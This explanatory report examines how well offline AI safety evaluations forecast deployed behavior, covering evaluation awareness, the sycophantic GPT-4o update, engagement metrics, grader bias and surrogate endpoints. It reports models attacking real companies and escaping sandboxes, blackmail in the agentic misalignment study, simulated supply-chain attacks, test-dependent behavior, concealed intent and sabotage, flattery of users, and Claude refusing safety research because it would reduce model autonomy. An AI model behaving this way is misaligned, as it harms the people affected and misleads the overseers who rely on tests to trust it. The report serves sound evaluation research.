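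Anthropic's replication would also have predicted its other incidents poorly. Opus 4.7 committed a severely harmful act in 22% of the replication's runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, yet it had previously attacked a real company in four separate runs. The replication mainly recreates the circumstances in which Mythos 5 went wrong, whereas Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for part of its exercise.

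Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but its tests of simulated coding and data work give some reason for doubt. Some tasks could not be finished without probing or breaking out of the permitted environment. According to Anthropic's published figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs on these tasks, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic nevertheless calls Mythos 5 the worst of its production models in these replications. It does not know how often real users set such tasks.

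### What the new audits say about newer models

The two organizations disagree about why newer Claude models do better. Anthropic credits changes in training, and its experiment with additional alignment tasks supports that explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate better alignment from greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of their simulated runs, while newer Claude models considered this much more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own audit of the still newer Mythos 5.2 found that such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts.

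Most of this evidence comes from the two organizations whose tests went wrong. One of them, Anthropic, also built the model at fault. Both have arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review the incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

The institute has also run its new audit before a release, so the result can serve as a forecast. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. But Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on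 a real network.

When OpenAI replayed employees' everyday coding tasks, Astra received fewer severe flags than Sol, the reverse of their ranking in the hacking exercises. Both results could be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. A developer who wants to know which model is safer has to decide which test is closer to what its users will do.

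## How much do results change when a model recognizes a test?

A test score predicts deployed behavior poorly if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently as a result. GPT-6 Astra may have done this in the simulated hacking exercises.

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Researchers use the term for three things: a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked, its unprompted mentions of a test, and changes in its behavior because it suspects a test. Only a change in behavior biases a metric. A model that recognizes every test still gets an accurate score if it behaves the same way with customers, and a model may behave better in tests without ever mentioning them.

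### Telling tests from real use when asked

To measure how well a model recognizes tests, researchers show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 transcripts to measure how well models recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which updates their method, reports that the highest scores among the nine leading models in the earlier study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The 12 models tested in *EvalDetectBench* scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, though the comparison only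 goes up to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Models also mistake real use for tests. Six models judged transcripts based on real coding work. All six found the ones written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most convincing, but still called them tests roughly 40% to 60% of the time. A model that labels 90% of a benchmark's items as tests may therefore just tend to call everything a test.

Models sometimes detect a test only by recognizing its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell tests from real requests, and the best scored 0.714. They then used prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

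A correct answer also doesn't show that the model recognized the test while working on it, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. The question itself may have led the model to suspect a test.

### Mentioning a test unprompted

Evaluators can instead search a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming.

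A model can become more likely to mention alignment testing even when its training includes no alignment tasks. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during one such stage of training for o3, a reasoning model, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Newer models often make such remarks too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

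Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes a test, because it can recognize one without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an internal signal of recognition in six open models. They compared each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an AI evaluator. The difference gave a direction that separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet the models showed any sign of awareness in at most 6.1% of their replies, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which replies showed it. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted this at least as well, so the signal may partly reflect something other than awareness.

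### Acting differently

The best-known comparison of behavior is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In 500 runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told the model to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment.

| What Opus 4 concluded | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
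|---|---|---|
| This is a test | 324 | 6.5% |
| This is real | 107 | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 69 | Not reported |

Every run used the same prompt, so differences between scenarios can't explain the gap. The gap is still a correlation, because reasoning focused on the threat of replacement could have led the model both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

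The added instruction provides better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled it. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in at least 86% of runs without the instruction and in at most 30% with it, counting every undecided run as blackmail. Making the model consider whether it was in a test therefore greatly reduced the misconduct, although being told to stop and deliberate may have contributed.

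Researchers can also change test awareness inside the model. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied covert actions, such as falsifying a log. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness made covert misconduct more common, while adding it made it less common.

Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using "steering", which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's activations while it writes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. However, those patterns may have other functions, and a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be worse at noticing that it is doing something wrong.

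A cleaner check is to train a model to behave differently in tests than in real use, so that the difference is known. Tim Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a harmless habit, training their model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) in tests but not in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made the model behave in a test as it did with real users. Steering can therefore expose a difference that researchers trained into a model, but it might not expose one that arose by itself.

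Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which mentioning a test had little influence on behavior. In one alignment test from OpenAI's work on o3, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began.

The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models often cheated and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If it holds more widely, Fable 5.2's 4.1% cheating rate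 on Gray Swan's tracker could understate how often the model cheats when it doesn't recognize a test.

In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

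### The bias can run either way

A test can overstate how well a model will behave once deployed if the model behaves better when watched, or understate it if the model behaves worse when nothing seems to be at stake.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, a less familiar finding than the reverse. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

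Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective made a large one, and the success rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. This evidence is unusually relevant because the study compared tests with real use, although situations treated as comparable can still differ in difficulty.

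Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini also took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a capture-the-flag exercise, as quoted in Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*. In one case, Gemini reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. Claude Mythos 5 justified its attacks on the real internet in a similar way.

Nayan and colleagues measured how compliance changed when they put different sentences around the same harmful requests. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered average compliance to 12.2%, slightly below the rate with a grader. Compliance therefore didn't fall only when the models were told about a test, and any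 reminder that the answer mattered may have made them more careful.

It is sometimes unclear whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a chance to sabotage an AI company's experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other model, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it did not, a difference that chance could easily produce.

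### Why dropping the aware runs does not help

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test may not correct the bias. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 simulated conversations in which someone tries to get another customer's address. Half are simple requests, and in the other half someone claiming to be a police officer says that a child is in danger. The pressure makes the agent more likely to leak the address, but it also makes the conversation look more like a test, and the agent never leaks when it suspects a test.

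| Conversation | Runs | Agent suspects a test | Leak rate when it does not | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 500 | 100 | 4% | 16 |
| Police officer | 500 | 400 | 20% | 20 |

Suppose live attempts are also split equally between the two, and the agent never suspects that a live attempt is a test. It would then leak the address in 12% of live attempts, the average of 4% and 20%. The next table shows what the shop would estimate from its simulated runs.

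| Method | Agent always mentions its suspicion | Agent mentions it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Count all runs | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Drop runs that mention a test | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Drop them, then weight both conversations equally | 12.0% | 5.1% |

Dropping the runs in which the agent says it suspects a test skews the results even if it always mentions its suspicion, because four-fifths of the remaining runs are simple requests. Weighting the two kinds of conversation equally corrects this. But equal weighting fails if the agent doesn't mention half its suspicions, because 250 of the 750 remaining runs are then ones in which it suspected a test and behaved well. The weighting also assumes that, within each kind of conversation, the agent is equally likely to suspect a test whether or not it would otherwise have leaked.

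In experiments, models have recognized tests without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add more type hints in tests. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one used them 65 points more often.

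Evaluators have sometimes discarded a whole test instead. Anthropic says it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets because the model often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The scenarios were all variations on three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognized them when it did not say so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment for a similar reason. Discarding a test avoids a misleading result, but it leaves the developer without a forecast of how the model will behave once deployed.

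### Making the test look like real work

Another approach is to remove the clues. Souly and colleagues tried this in the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 case study on sabotage of safety research. Petri's auditor model often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the researchers gave it a realistic pattern to follow. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model. They copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long tasks, and presented the result as a version that Anthropic used internally.

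Each scenario combined a research aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, with a task, such as writing training data. In some scenarios, the research would change the tested model, which gave it a possible motive for sabotage. In others, the model worked without a user.

To check how realistic their simulations were, the researchers summarized tasks that colleagues at their institute had given to Claude Code, simulated the same tasks, and asked models to pick out the simulation from a pair of transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, and the other two models did worse than chance. The check did not include GPT-5, the fourth model in the study.

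This result applies to ordinary coding tasks, but all three models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were so high. A more convincing imitation of the software cannot fix that. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Souly and colleagues consider some of this awareness unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use the models in the most worrying situations.

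With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. The auditor could rewind a conversation and try again when the model became suspicious, so the final versions contained fewer mentions. Keeping only those versions carries the same risk as dropping runs in which the model shows awareness of a test, since the auditor may have found a version in which the model was suspicious but did not say so. The researchers expect this effect to be small with current models.

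An AI grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but human reviewers judged them all to be false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for doing less than its best. The absence of confirmed sabotage is some evidence in the models' favor. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, though, a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and a scenario it can recognize as a test is unlikely to reveal such behavior.

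One behavior in the study also appeared in real use. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulations, sometimes because the research would reduce a model's autonomy. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to format some scenario descriptions while preparing the study, it refused because the research involved deception.

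## What if the live measurement is itself a poor guide to alignment?

Evaluators judge an offline test by comparing its score with a live measurement, such as a click-through rate or a count of flagged replies. If the live measurement doesn't reflect what people want, an offline score can predict the measurement accurately and still mislead the developer.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

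In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update had passed review.

The offline evaluations, which covered math, coding, chat and personality, "generally looked good". The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The account gives no figures for the offline evaluations or the A/B test.

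Some expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good offline results and a good A/B test, and released the update.

The offline and live results agreed, but neither measured sycophancy. The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal it because the update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

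The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Live use therefore showed the problem, but the A/B test's averages had not.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving testers' judgment more weight and to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the week of the withdrawal, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

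For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model's sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages was 64% lower than GPT-4o's (0.052 against 0.145). In an early A/B test, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. So once OpenAI measured sycophancy directly, its offline and live results improved by similar amounts.

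### What people click and what they say they want

Most large social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Some offline scores predict clicks well, but people also click on things they would rather not see.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The study did not randomly assign people to one feed or the other, so it does not show the effects of using either feed for months.

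The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
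| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But overall, people only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to the most recent ones, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's political opponents was about as common in both feeds. Stated preferences can therefore also be a poor guide to what is good for public debate.

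The researchers caution that the simulated feed could choose from only about twenty tweets per person. They add that participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and that rating so many tweets may have tired them. It is also unclear whether the effects last, since a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months.

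Engagement is still useful because it is far more plentiful than survey answers and helps predict whether people will return, and Milli and colleagues do not propose discarding it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop of platform employees and academics. In a 2020 experiment, switching people to a mostly chronological feed cut the time they spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% and 20%, respectively. The usual feeds also included quality filters, so ranking by engagement may not be the reason they showed fewer of these posts.

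Some kinds of engagement reflect people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They tended to like and repost content that matched their stated values, but their replies showed little or no such match, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The finding about replies is tentative because the study recorded only about 65 of them. X's feed algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

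### Harms that users do not notice or report

The man who persuaded the shop's agent to give him an address would probably rate the conversation highly. If the woman who lives there is not his sister, she is the one at risk, but she can't rate the conversation because she wasn't part of it.

Users may also approve of a reply that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one, assigned at random. People who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test based on those ratings would favor the sycophantic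 version. The study measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized, and some may have been in the right.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

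Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Users therefore seem to give low thumbs ratings to harmful conversations mainly when they recognize the harm. The evidence is limited because the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

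### Effects that take longer than the experiment

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which such a test would probably have shown the opposite of the long-term effect. Facebook removed some quality filters from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made tabloid-style videos less prominent, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

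Both companies measured activity, which is easy to track for years. Loneliness, poor decisions and dependence on an AI adviser may develop just as slowly, but they leave less evidence in a usage log.

Even a long A/B test misses effects that reach both groups. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with the old algorithm will see those posts too. Comparing the groups would then understate the harm.

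### When one grader scores both samples

Developers often use the same AI grader to count bad replies both in an offline test and in live use. This avoids differences caused by switching graders, but it can hide the grader's mistakes.

Suppose the shop has improved its offline test so that each version of its agent leaks private data exactly as often in the test as in live use. The same grader checks samples from both and misses half of all leaks.

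| Version | True rate per 100,000, offline and live | Grader's rate, offline and live | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | 15 | 1x |
| Birch | 80 | 40 | 1x |
| Cedar | 200 | 100 | 1x |

All three forecasts look perfect, although every reported rate is half the true one. If the shop's limit is 50 leaks per 100,000 conversations, Birch appears to meet it both before and after release, even though its true rate is 80.

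The ranking can also be wrong. If Cedar words its leaks so that the grader misses 95% of them, its reported rate falls to 10 in both samples, and the worst version looks like the safest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same estimate of the grader's accuracy can also reverse their order, with high apparent confidence.

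False alarms can make a bad forecast look good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how a grader's two kinds of error affect a reported rate. If θ is the true rate, s the share of real cases the grader catches and f the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

In the shop's original test, Ash leaked data 3 times per 100,000 conversations offline and 30 times live, so the offline forecast was off by 10x. If the grader catches half the leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it reports about 101.5 leaks offline (1.5 real and 100 false) and 115 live (15 real and 100 false). The forecast then appears to be off by only 1.13x.

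Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This recovers the true rates if the shop knows s and f, which it can estimate by having people label a sample. Removing false alarms takes fairly little work, since staff need to read only the 115 flagged conversations. Finding the missed leaks is much harder, because there are 15 among the other 99,885 conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one or two.

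Williams and colleagues used the same graders on replayed and live ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that even validated graders may be imperfect and that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning. If a model hid its intent equally well in both sets of conversations, the forecast could look accurate even though the graders had missed the deception in both.

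AI graders often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent graders would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent graders, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families did not remove the shared errors. A grader can also share errors with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

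### Better live measures and their costs

Surveys can measure things that clicks don't, such as whether a post was worth someone's time. In a 15-day Facebook test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, using predicted answers to that question to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. But few people answer surveys, and the wording affects the results. The correlation between one platform's predictions and users' actual answers was only about 0.2. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are usually below 0.05 standard deviations, and an experiment needs about 6,300 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting even an effect of that size. Surveys also miss problems that people don't notice, as the high quality ratings for sycophantic replies show.

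Experts can recognize harms that users miss. In an October 2025 update on ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. But expert time is expensive, and reading private conversations intrudes on users. A reviewer would have to read an average of about 3,300 of Ash's conversations to find one leak.

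People who disagree with a grader can also be wrong. When OpenAI checked the grader it used to find GPT-5's factual errors, human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time. Closer inspection suggested that the grader was more often right about the errors the reviewers disputed.

Delayed outcomes, such as whether a user repaired a friendship or a customer was still satisfied six months later, are closer to what people care about. Measuring them means following people over time, which raises privacy problems. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they usually could not see what users did next. A long experiment also keeps some people on the worse version, and the developer may replace the model before the results arrive.

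Incident reports can reveal rare, severe harms, including harm to people who never used the system. They take little effort to collect but a lot to investigate, and some people file false reports to get others' content removed. The number of reports does not show how often harm occurs, because victims may not notice it, as happened with two of the organizations that Claude models broke into. A fall in reports can therefore mean either that the system is causing less harm or that fewer people are noticing it.

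## What makes an offline metric a valid stand-in, and does it stay valid once systems are optimized for it?

An offline metric can stand in for live behavior if it measures the property the developer cares about, the test includes the situations that come up in deployment, and the test environment responds as the real one does. If the developer also uses the scores to choose or train systems, changes that improve the score must also improve the live outcome. Medical researchers have studied this last requirement for decades because they often judge drugs by a quick measurement instead of by survival.

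### Measuring the intended property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the property it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that cannot be measured directly (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). The shop can count how many of its 500 questions an agent answers acceptably, but it cannot directly measure whether the agent respects privacy.

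*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. In its example, a system that solves International Math Olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but its success on the Olympiad problems is much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

When construct validity fails, a score can improve for the wrong reason. Suppose the shop's grader counts a reply as a leak only if it contains a street address. An agent would pass if it told the man that his sister lives above the bakery opposite the station, or if it refused to tell customers where their own parcels are going.

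*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Alignment benchmarks often targeted concepts with disputed definitions, such as harmlessness. A benchmark without evidence of construct validity may still be valid, but a developer has little basis for relying on it.

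### Matching the situations and the surroundings

Coverage is the share of deployment situations that the test also contains. A test provides no direct evidence about situations it leaves out. Anthropic's audits, for example, did not include hacking exercises that had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 behaved worst in such an exercise.

Gaps in coverage can be hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math benchmark built from an exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review included any items sampled at random from a defined set of tasks.

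An unrealistic test environment produces scores that depend on its flaws. This explains the simulated robots that slid along walls and probably most of OpenAI's error in predicting calculator hacking. OpenAI's same simulation predicted lying about tools almost exactly, so a test environment can be accurate enough for one behavior but not for another.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rated 19 studies of behavior such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalize to real deployment. No study scored high on generalizing to deployment. A high score may be impossible for the most dangerous behavior, because researchers cannot responsibly give a system the chance to copy itself across the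 real internet. The ratings cover systems available up to mid-2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

### Standing in for survival

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, mainly because it gives results sooner. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 years for 20% to have relapsed or died. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths might therefore finish in about half the time. Developers similarly use offline metrics to get results sooner.

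In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out Prentice's criteria in four parts:

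1. Z affects T.
2. Z affects S.
3. T depends on S.
4. Once S is known, Z provides no further information about T, so P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

For the shop, Z is a change in training, S is the offline leak rate and T is the live leak rate. Suppose two versions both leak 8 times per 100,000 conversations offline, one because it learned to check who is asking and the other because it memorized the test questions. Their live leak rates will probably differ. Knowing how the shop trained each version then helps predict its live rate, so the offline rate fails the fourth criterion.

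That criterion is very hard to meet because the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A surrogate can also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. By the same reasoning, a metric that works for judging changes to an agent's system prompt may not work for changes to its training.

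### Correlation across patients and across trials

Buyse and colleagues distinguish two relationships that people often confuse. At the individual level, patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more.

A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how much a treatment will help them. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on how often the cancer disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events (R² = 0.03). The number of trials was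 small, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R² was only 0.25.

One likely reason is confounding. Patients with less aggressive tumors are more likely both to have no cancer left at surgery and to stay well. This makes the two outcomes correlated across patients, even if making the cancer disappear in more of them would not prevent any relapses.

AI models can have the same problem. More capable models may both score better on a safety test and behave better with customers, so scores and behavior can be correlated across many models even if training on the test improves only the score. Cedar leaks data 20 times per 100,000 conversations offline and 200 times live. If the shop trains Cedar until its offline rate matches Ash's 3, the perfect correlation among the shop's three versions suggests that Cedar's live rate will fall to 30. But if Cedar has only learned to refuse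 requests worded like those in the test, its live rate may still be 200.

Comparing changes gives more relevant evidence than comparing models. The Amazon and Netflix studies both tested whether a difference in the offline result came with a difference in the live one. OpenAI's high correlation was across behaviors, so it doesn't provide this kind of evidence. Its simulation's good record of predicting the direction of large changes is more informative, but each of those changes came from a whole new model, so it doesn't show that the simulation can be used to judge a single change in training.

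### When a better score means a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with survival and still kill patients, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The best-known case concerns irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who have them are more likely to die, so doctors hoped that suppressing them would save lives. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reviews a trial in which two drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. The trial's full report covered 1,498 patients who took one of the drugs or a placebo.

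The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for 1,000 patients who take a drug and 1,000 who do not.

| Group | Irregular beats | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | Frequent | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| No drug | Rare | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Drug | Frequent | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Drug | Rare | 900 | 90 | 10% |

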